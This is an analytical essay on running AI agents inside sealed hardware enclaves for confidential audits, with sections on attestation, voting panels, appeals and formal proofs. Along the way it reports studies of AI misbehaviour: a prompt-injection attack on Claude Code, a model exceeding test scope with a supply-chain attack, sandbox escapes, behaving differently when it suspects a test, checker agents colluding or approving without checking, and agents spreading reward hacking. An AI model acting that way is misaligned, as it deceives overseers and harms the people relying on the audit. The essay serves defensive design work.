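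An agent that resists every attack in a test may still fail against a new one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode where an automatic safety check replaces the user's approval. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

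The two results are compatible. If the firm had drawn 720 attacks at random from all possible ones, its result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.4% of attacks work. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so 72 is a fairer sample size, which raises the limit to about 4%. But an attacker doesn't choose at random and needs only one attack that works.

Neither 0% nor 80% is a good estimate for the weekly audit. Claude Code can act on a user's computer, which gives an attacker many ways to do harm, while the audit's agent can only read, search and answer. But the company writes all 10,000 records and needs to change only one word of output. The parties would learn more by paying skilled attackers, before signing the plan, to try to get a false "no" from the planned audit with the same model and prompts.

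### Guessing when the facts are missing

Even if nobody plants anything, the agent will find records it can't classify. It may then guess, and an auditor who sees only a "yes" or a "no" can't tell whether the answer is a guess or a finding.

Artificial Analysis measures a similar tendency with factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. In November, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the firm's overall index in October. 虎嗅网 gives Carbon's hallucination rate as 11%. The rate for its predecessor, Argon, was only 4%, although Argon scored nine points lower on the overall index. A more capable model may therefore be more likely to guess when it doesn't know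 the answer.

Astra's 59% rate covers only the questions it couldn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that Astra would get 59% of audits wrong. Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. The test also measures what a model knows, whereas the audit's agent can read the records.

The rates matter for how the parties write the plan. If the agent may answer only "yes" or "no", even a model that would otherwise report uncertainty has to guess. Allowing "unclear" as a third answer raises the most that one run can reveal only slightly, from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. The agent should also be able to mark single records as unclear in its notes, so that ordinary code can count them. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 records are too ambiguous to classify. If the rates held here, Astra would guess on about 12 of them and Argon on about one.

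### Taking what the task does not include

The hardware keeps outsiders out of the enclave, but it doesn't restrict what an agent can reach inside, which may include the key that decrypts the data, the key that signs the result, and the other party's documents.

An agent may exceed the scope of a task to finish it, as an incident in July showed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

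Newer models have done better in their developers' tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, in Anthropic's controlled tests. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their authorized scope when a task was difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

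Even a low rate of misuse would be too high for an agent that could reach the signing key. If the agent had a 3% chance of misusing the key in each weekly run, it would have a 79% chance of doing so at least once in a year. But the parties decide what the agent can reach, so this problem depends less on the model than any other problem with the agents' conduct. The program can keep the keys in a part of the enclave that is closed to the agent, give the agent no network connection, and leave the signing to ordinary code that both sides have read.

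### Suspecting a test

The parties can test a sealed model on made-up financial records before they rely on it, but the test is less informative if the model detects that the records are fake and behaves differently as a result.

Current models often suspect that they are in a test. This matters only if the suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for cases where it did by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

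A model may also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation may have been partly an excuse. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and advise evaluators to count bad behavior as evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real.

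An enclave could easily look like a test to an agent, because it has no user to talk to, no internet access, a fixed question and a set of secret records. Without a network connection, the agent can't attack anyone outside, but it might read the records less carefully if it thinks they are fake. The parties can reduce this problem by making their trials as similar as possible to the real audit, with the same plan, prompts and kinds of records. The agent may still suspect a test, but it should do so about equally often in the trials and the audit, so the trials would still be a fair guide to how it behaves in the audit.

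Outside an enclave, developers can also monitor an agent, usually by having another model review its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitoring is harder still in an enclave that erases the agent's notes after each run. Anthropic found the first three cases of unintended internet access by models by searching about 141,000 saved transcripts. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million. Anthropic could not have done these searches if those models had worked in enclaves that erased everything.

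The parties to the audit could keep the notes, encrypted with a key that only an approved program in an enclave can use, and have that program search them if someone later finds a problem. This would suit the weekly audit, where the company keeps its own records anyway, but it would suit the sale of an idea less well, because the inventor agreed to show the idea only if no copy would remain after a failed deal.

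## Whether several agents are safer than one

A single agent may guess, follow planted instructions or run on a rigged model, so the parties may want more than one in the enclave. Each party can send its own agent, so that neither has to rely on one that might favor the other side. For example, the buyer and seller of an idea can each have an agent bargain over the price. Several agents can also do the same task separately and vote, so that one model's mistake doesn't decide the result. Or one agent can do the work while another checks it before anything leaves, as the monitor and rewriter do in Duddu and He's system.

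In a sale, each side can send its own agent because either side can walk away. But the weekly audit has to end in an answer. If the company's agent argued for "no" and the auditor's for "yes", a third agent would have to decide, so an audit needs voting or checking instead.

### Five models from five countries

A commenter on Rinberg's post suggested a panel of five closed models, made by five auditing start-ups in five countries, with a gate that releases only the majority's answer. The company would have no private copies of the models to test planted text on. One of the makers might have trained its model to leak secrets through false answers, but the commenter reasoned that three of the five makers would have to collude to leak anything.

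The vote could also reduce honest mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three models are, and if their errors are independent, the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86%. If all five err on the same cases, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Despite the protection against collusion, a single rigged model decides the answer when the four honest models split two against two. If each honest model errs independently 10% of the time, this happens in about 4.9% of runs, and it would happen more often with ambiguous records. The gate should also keep the tally secret, since a count of "yes" votes from 0 to 5 can carry about 2.6 bits of information.

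### How often models make the same mistake

Recent measurements suggest that a real panel would be much closer to 10% than to 0.86%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, k models with an average correlation of φ are worth

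k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters. The nine models were worth 2.18 voters, and panels of five were worth about 1.96. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

If the five models in the audit had errors correlated at 0.39, their majority would be wrong about 7.4% of the time. (This calculation uses a beta-binomial model, which treats some records as harder than others for every model.)

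Choosing models from different developers may not help much. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent voters. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent voters.

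A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they share more of their errors.

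The parties can test a panel on invented records before they sign the plan, but they have to test all the models together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that two panels can have the same error rates and the same correlations between pairs of models, yet differ in how often every model fails at once. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems and found 17 that every model got wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. Newer models may solve some of these problems, but the parties would still need to know how often all the models in their own panel fail together.

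They should test it against planted text too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which participants could see which attacks worked on one model and adapt them for others. A company under audit could do the same with any models it can access, and it would need to fool only three of the five.

### One agent checking another

With a checker, a mistake gets through only if both agents make it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance of this as a formula. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim with probability

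p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, the chance that both accept a given false claim is 1% if their errors are independent and 4.2% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. The researchers found that average correlation between models of the same family when they read each model's judgment from its internal activations. The average for models from different families was 0.26, which would lower the chance to 3.3%. The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, and with another way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The parties should therefore care more about a checker's accuracy than about who made it.

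Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key, which would be useful in an enclave. Ordinary code could ask each model whether a record contains a real customer conversation and, separately, whether it contains none. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. If both models do this on the same record, the code has detected a shared mistake without anyone opening the record, and it can count the record as unclear. The test misses cases where a model gets both questions wrong. It caught between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in the models' text answers.

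An agent assigned to check another's work may also approve it without checking. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents reviewed each other's work under a rule that they could approve it only after seeing the complete log. The logs were too long to send through the channel between them, but a reward favored approval, and the pairs learned to approve without seeing the complete log. After Cahyono told them that the reward had ended, they still did so in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Replacing one agent in a pair didn't stop the other from approving this way.

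Wiping both agents' memories ended the habit, and so did repairing the channel so that complete logs got through. After the repair, the agents accepted at most 2 of 45 pieces of deliberately faulty work. An enclave that erases everything between runs already applies the first remedy. To apply the second, the plan has to give the checker the full records, because a checker that sees only the first agent's summary is in the same position as Cahyono's agents before the repair.

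### How cheating spreads

Agents that share notes can also learn bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricking the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

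In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, for example by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. Vaid then gave teams a shared file showing each member's work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. A reviewing agent rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When agents saw one cheater's work with no verdict on it, 61 of 80 cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, where the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

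The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the rates could be quite different for agents that read records.

Still, something similar could happen in the audit. If the program accepts an agent's work once all 10,000 records have labels, an agent could pass by labeling most of them without reading them. If the agents shared a notes file, the others would see that this had worked, and nobody outside the enclave could see the file or step in.

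Keeping the agents apart until they vote would stop cheating from spreading among them. If five agents each had a 7% chance of cheating, independently of one another, three or more would cheat in about 0.3% of runs, compared with 99.8% if each had a 94% chance.

However, separating the agents doesn't prevent the first cheat. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The audit's program should therefore not tell the agents what counts as finished work. It could instead mix in invented records with known labels and reject the work of any agent that mislabels too many of them.

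### Whether agents should talk before they vote

If the agents never talk, they can't correct each other's mistakes. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested how much discussion helps by having three copies of a small model answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own. Three rounds of debate improved accuracy by at most about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers. All three copies also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

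On questions where the three copies initially disagreed, they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate. Copies that reconsidered alone were still equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Much of the change came from reading the others' answers. In about half to two-thirds of the cases where a debater changed its answer, it had settled on the new one before writing any reasoning of its own. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI judges, which tended to join their panel's majority whether or not it was right.

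Discussion between different models looks more promising. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room. The estimates they agreed on were more accurate than the average of their separate estimates on all four tasks, including spotting sabotage in transcripts of an AI agent's work. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. Part of the difference may be whether agents voice disagreement, which *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) identifies as the condition for discussion to beat a vote.

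The audit could use both methods. The five models would vote separately, and ordinary code would store their votes. If they disagreed, they could discuss the evidence, but the discussion could only change the majority's answer to "unclear". One persuasive agent could then block an answer but couldn't replace it with a false one.

### Agents that cooperate in secret

Agents may also cooperate against the people who rely on them. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered LLM agents playing a game a secret way to coordinate with one partner, and told them it was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two refused, but often accepted when the offer was described neutrally, with no mention of unfairness.

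An alliance also needed the partner's consent. Two of the models mostly chose a partner that always refused, so most of the alliances they sought never formed. Such refusals are a reason to mix models even if their errors are correlated. Honest auditing agents, unlike the players, have nothing to win, but a maker could train a rigged model to look for partners.

The simplest defense against coordination between the agents is to give them no way to communicate. This doesn't rule out coordination entirely. Cahyono cites earlier work in which models of the same family tended to make the same choice without communicating.

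### Attesting each agent and its tools

Both sides need to verify that the agreed models are running and that the agents really are apart. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a system called Omega that runs many agents in one protected virtual machine and measures each of them separately:

1. The user checks an attestation of the platform (the processor, the GPU and Omega's own software) by the steps described earlier. This happens only once.
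2. The first time an agent application runs, Omega measures its code, its model and the rules set for it, and stores the digests.
3. After each run, Omega measures only the new parts, which are the input, the user's rules and the result. It returns them with the stored digests.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. For five agents with five different models, the first run would need about 95 seconds of attestation, which hardly matters in a weekly audit. The test agents used a model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models would take longer. Each step of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation.

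The rules can specify which tools an agent may use, how many times, and which other agents it may contact. A program outside the agent enforces them and logs every action. For a panel, the rules could forbid all contact before the vote, and both sides could confirm from the attestation that this ban was in force. Omega's design also attests tools, to detect any that imitate or replace an approved one. In the sale of an idea, the seller could check the rules that bind the buyer's agent without seeing its budget.

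Attestation is less informative for closed models. Each of the five start-ups could recognize its own model's digest, but everyone else could confirm only that the model was the one they had tested.

The prototype also lacks the hardware barrier meant to separate the agents from the software supervising them. Bodea and colleagues estimate that it would add at most 0.03% to the running time. Their threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks. Since all the agents share one virtual machine, a host that broke into it with an attack like DDRop could read all their data and fake the whole vote.

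The parties could run each agent on a separate machine with a different host. As with running the audit twice, this makes a forged answer harder to produce, but the records can leak from more places. Forough and colleagues list attestation across chains of agents as an open problem, but a panel is easier to attest because its members don't pass work to each other. Each machine could sign its own vote and the parties could count the votes themselves, though each run would then release up to five bits instead of one.

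## Whether outsiders can check a result without seeing the data

Suppose the weekly audit releases a signed "no". The auditor can't open the records, and the enclave has erased the agents' notes. To rely on the answer, the auditor has to believe four things:

- The program that both sides approved produced the answer.
- The records it read were the company's real ones.
- The agents judged those records correctly.
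- The company kept nothing relevant out of the enclave.

A genuine attestation supports only the first. If the company runs the approved program on invented records, the attestation is just as valid.

### A signed record for each step

An attestation made at startup identifies a program but doesn't connect it to any particular answer. Duddu and He make this connection in their Trusted Model Environment with a chain of signed records. Each record contains a digest and the verifier's nonce:

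1. **Model.** The program computes a digest of the model's weights once, at startup.
2. **Input.** It computes a digest of each party's data, so nobody can later claim that the model read something else.
3. **Inference.** The next digest covers the instructions, the answer, and the records from the first two steps.
4. **Filter.** The monitor's verdict gets a record that includes the one from the inference step. If the rewriter changes the answer, another record connects the new text to the old.

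Since later records include earlier ones, changing the model or an input invalidates every record after it. The auditor checks the signatures and recomputes the digests of anything they are allowed to see, such as the question and the released answer. For the company's data, the auditor compares the digest with the one the company published beforehand.

If the program has to read a whole database, it also signs the number of records it read. The company computes a digest of each record, then repeatedly combines the digests in pairs until only one is left, called a Merkle root. The auditor checks that the root matches the published one and that the count is 10,000. The company can later prove that a particular record was among the 10,000 by revealing it along with 14 digests, while the other records stay private.

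If a record is short and predictable, such as a nine-digit account number, anyone who has its digest can compute the digests of all possible values and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each record before computing its digest prevents this. Duddu and He mention this precaution for results that several parties share in one batch, but the records themselves need it too.

The chain takes little time to produce. Computing a digest of the weights took about a minute per model. For questions about a document, the other records added about 0.1% to the running time if the hardware signed each one, and less than 0.01% if the hardware certified a signing key once and the program then signed with it.

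But the hardware only certifies the digests that the approved program computes; it doesn't check the model's work. If that program cuts off records that are too long for the model's input, the signed count will still be 10,000.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

An earlier design used signed records to test a model whose maker won't share its weights, with questions that the auditor won't share either. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed three steps:

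1. The maker can have an enclave produce a smaller version of the model by storing its weights less precisely. The enclave signs a statement that the small version came from the large one.
2. The maker sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, together with digests of the model and the test.
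3. When people use the model later, it runs in an enclave that checks its digest against the log. Each answer comes with a signed record that connects it to the prompt, the model and the score.

The last step prevents the maker from having one model tested and giving customers another.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic language. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices show that this figure is for a processor without an enclave.

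The small version got 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions right, and the more precise version on the GPU got 58.9%, partly because it could take longer inputs. So a signed statement that one model came from another doesn't show that they behave alike. A maker that tests the small version and deploys the more precise one has only an approximate score for the model it deploys.

Most of the overhead came from working without a GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of NVIDIA's GPU enclaves at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Researchers have also found other uses for signed results. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists systems that certify a model's accuracy or fairness, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation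 to funding decisions.

Availability is now a bigger obstacle than cost. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, compared four large vendors and found that none offered attested inference through its API. Google, for example, rents out enclaves but doesn't give Gemini customers an attestation. An auditor who tests a closed model through such an API has to trust the vendor about which model answered.

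### When the approved program is faulty

The intruder at NEAR AI exploited bugs in software that outsiders had reviewed, and attestation can't reveal such bugs. A machine-checked proof can rule out some of them. Someone writes a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must or must not do, and then a proof that the program meets it. A small, well-tested program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof.

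Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI has made them much faster to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzzing tests, which feed a program many inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team converted these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would crash the tested programs. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the project found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

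The parties have to read the specification but not the proofs, which the checker verifies. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the chip executes instructions.

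These proofs work well with attestation because they are about the compiled program that the machine runs. The measurement can identify exactly that file, so the parties don't have to trust the compiler that produced it. So far, however, Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V chips and those for Signal are for Arm chips, while Intel's and AMD's enclaves use the x86 instruction set. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published proof that covers a complete x86 Linux program.

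In the weekly audit, the output limit is the best candidate for a proof. Its specification is short: whatever text the model produces, only "yes", "no" or "unclear" leaves the enclave, and always at the agreed time. The parties could also use a proven kernel, the core of an operating system, to prevent the agent from accessing the signing key. In August, the company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof for Arm chips that the seL4 kernel prevents applications from learning information without authorization. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that when providers promise zero data retention, evidence that the software enforces the promise is missing. A proof could supply that evidence.

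A proof can't show that the agents judged correctly, because the question they were asked has no exact definition. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that even for ordinary code, the hard part is now deciding what to prove.

A proof also covers only the code it describes. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a proven version of zlib, a compression library, revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that the library runs on. Rinberg's prototype has a similar weakness because it runs on Python. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write proofs about 16% of the program that runs most Python code. This produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. A small compiled program that doesn't need Python should therefore enforce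 the output limit.

### Whether the records are true and complete

If the company publishes its commitment just before the audit, it can first remove whatever looks bad. It would have less opportunity to do so if its systems committed to records as they created them. For example, each new training job could add a log entry with a digest of its dataset and the digest of the previous entry, and the company could publish the latest digest every day. Removing a job later would change every digest after it, which outsiders could detect by comparing the new digests with the published ones. The company could still write a false entry, but it would have to do so when the job started, perhaps before it knew what the auditor would ask.

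The commenter who suggested the panel of five models also thought companies could too easily tamper with data they submit themselves. The commenter therefore proposed connecting the enclave directly to the data center so that it could make many queries itself. An agent could then follow a dataset's name from a log to the place where the company stores the data. But the company would still run the systems that answer the queries, and could program them to give the enclave different answers than its engineers get. The company would also see each query and learn what the auditor is looking for. The enclave could hide this by downloading everything in a fixed order.

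Neither method can detect a training job that never appears in the company's systems. Rinberg distinguishes between a positive commitment, that the agreed check ran and gave this answer, and a negative one, that the company isn't doing the forbidden thing somewhere else. The enclave provides only the first, so Rinberg relies on the human evaluator's visits for the second.

On a visit, the evaluator could pick records at random from the company's live systems and ask for proof that each was in the last commitment. If 1% of the records are missing from the commitment, 300 picks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% are missing, the chance is 26%. The evaluator should choose the dates of visits, because a company that knows them in advance can hide omissions beforehand. Random picks can't find missing records on a cluster the evaluator doesn't know about.

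Scher and Thiergart describe a check for hidden work that they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify the register, and shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. Suppose the company has 10,000 GPUs, which provide 1.68 million GPU-hours a week, and can account for 98% of those hours. The remaining 33,600 hours are far too few to train a leading model from scratch. But training an existing model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of customer conversations takes only about 420 GPU-hours, if each GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Compute accounting therefore suits a treaty on large training runs better than this audit.

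The auditor could instead start from the finished models. Every model that customers use has a digest, and the company would have to produce a training log entry for each one and for any earlier model it was built from. A model without an entry would reveal that a training job had been left out of the log. The signed answers in Attestable Audits would let customers check which model they are using. This doesn't work for models that the company uses only internally, so for those the auditor has to rely on visits, interviews and whistleblowers.

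### Ten false alarms a week

Suppose the records are genuine and complete, and none contains a customer conversation. If the agent wrongly flags one harmless record in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will raise about ten false alarms in an audit of 10,000 records. The chance that it raises none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If one flag is enough for a "yes", the audit will almost certainly return "yes" whether or not the company did anything wrong, so the auditor learns almost nothing from that result.

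To give an honest company a 95% chance of a "no", the agent could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 195,000. Duddu and He's results suggest that a small model may be far from this. In tests with 200 answers, their monitor raised between 0 and 19 false alarms, at worst flagging about 17% of the answers that contained no leak. Checking answers for leaks is a different task from flagging records, and a stronger model would probably do better, but even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would take some work to reach.

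Errors tend to cluster. If the company has a dataset of 200 similar invented dialogues, the agent may flag all of them or none. If it flags all 200 in one audit out of twenty, it averages ten false alarms per audit, but 95% of its audits have none. The parties therefore have to measure both the error rate per record and how often a whole set of harmless records leads to a "yes".

They could also require more than one flag. If the errors are independent and the program answers "yes" only when the agent flags more than 20 records, an honest company would get a false "yes" about once in 630 audits. A company with 15 real conversations in its records would get a "yes" 93% of the time, assuming the agent finds them all. With five, it would get a "yes" 5% of the time. This works for an auditor looking for large-scale use of customers' data but not for one who wants to find a single case.

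### Appeals inside the enclave

Rinberg proposes to deal with false alarms through appeals. If a flag is wrong, he argues, there must be some fact that shows it is wrong, and the company has a reason to produce it. In the weekly audit, an appeal could work as follows:

1. The program sends the company the numbers of the flagged records in encrypted form. This reveals no secrets, since the company owns the records.
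2. The company has a few days to send the enclave more evidence, such as a contract showing that actors wrote a dialogue. It can also propose a new question of the same kind whose answer would clear it.
3. Agents in the enclave assess the appeal with prompts that both sides signed beforehand. The company therefore can't use it to send data out, and the auditor can't use it to widen the investigation.
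4. The program releases its final answer on a fixed day. If it released a "no" at once and a "yes" only after an appeal, a delay would reveal that the agents had flagged something.

Rinberg would make the agents more suspicious so that they miss less, and rely on appeals to remove the false alarms. This makes sense because nobody will appeal a wrong "no", since the company has no reason to and the auditor can't see what the agents missed. But the approach depends on whether an innocent company can clear itself.

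### Whether an innocent company can always clear itself

Rinberg expects a company to have evidence against a flag when the flag is wrong and to lack it when the flag is right, but neither is certain. Suppose the company bought a set of invented dialogues years ago from a seller that has since closed, and nobody kept the paperwork. A flag on those dialogues would be wrong, but the company would have no document to show it. Even if the company had a 95% chance of clearing each false alarm, it would clear all ten in only 60% of audits. At 99%, it would clear all ten in 90% of audits.

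If the plan doesn't specify whether to count a dialogue that a model wrote after reading real ones, no document can settle the question. If the agent misread a clear record, more context may not help, because the same model may misread it again. In that case, the company could show the auditor that one record, with its 14 digests to prove that it was in the commitment. This would work for a harmless dialogue but not for a record that contains a trade secret.

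A guilty company can also forge evidence. It could write a memo in a few minutes saying that contractors made up the dialogues, and the agents can't call the contractors to check. The plan could require an outsider, such as the dataset's seller, to have signed the evidence, or the company to have published a digest of it before the flag. Both rules make forgery harder, but they also make it harder for an honest company with poor records to clear itself.

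A company might also keep changing its appeal until it succeeds. Rinberg proposes a public ledger that nobody can edit, which would record every appeal and rejection. For each successful appeal, a model in the enclave would add a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." An honest company's ledger would show an occasional correction, while repeated probing would show many rejections.

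The ledger doesn't reveal when a company practices on its own copy of an open model and files only the version that works. It also relies on false alarms being rare. An honest company with ten false alarms a week would file 520 appeals a year, and many rejections could simply mean poor paperwork.

The ledger could also leak more information than the audit itself. A five-token summary can carry about 85 bits, compared with 52 bits for a year of one-bit answers. Choosing each summary from a list of 16 fixed reasons would limit it to 4 bits, but 520 summaries could still carry 2,080 bits. The parties would do better to keep the ledger inside the enclave and release only a warning if the number of rejected appeals passes an agreed limit.

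### Planted records and second runs

The invented records with known labels that catch cheating agents can also show how often honest agents are wrong. Researchers have long used this method to check work they can't observe. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) cites its use in volunteer computing, where projects run on computers lent by strangers. Tasks with known answers reduced errors there with little overhead.

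The auditor could send the enclave 100 invented customer conversations, which the program would mix in with the company's records. If the agents find all 100, the auditor can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 3% of conversations like these. The program removes the planted records before it works out the company's answer. It should release only whether the agents passed, because an exact score from 0 to 100 could carry another 6.7 bits of information.

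Harmless planted records can measure false alarms in the same way, but the test needs many more of them. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the agents would have to read about 3,000 such records without flagging any. Showing that it is below one in 195,000 would take about 585,000 records, and someone would have to be sure that none contained a real conversation. The parties could run most of this test outside the enclave before the audit.

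Planted records are useful only to the extent that they resemble real ones. An auditor who has never seen the company's data may invent conversations that are easier to spot than real ones. The visiting evaluator could help by writing some that imitate the company's real data.

Running the audit again on another machine can expose a fault or tampering. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a version for training that takes less computation, in which an enclave on the CPU recomputes a random sample of an untrusted GPU's work. But a second run with the same model repeats the model's mistakes of judgment.

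A second run with a better model could correct some of those mistakes, even years later. The company would submit the same files again, and the original commitment would show that it hadn't changed them. The new model might find a conversation that the first one missed and that an appeal would never have revealed. For this to work, the plan has to require the company to keep the files, and it has to count losing them as a violation.
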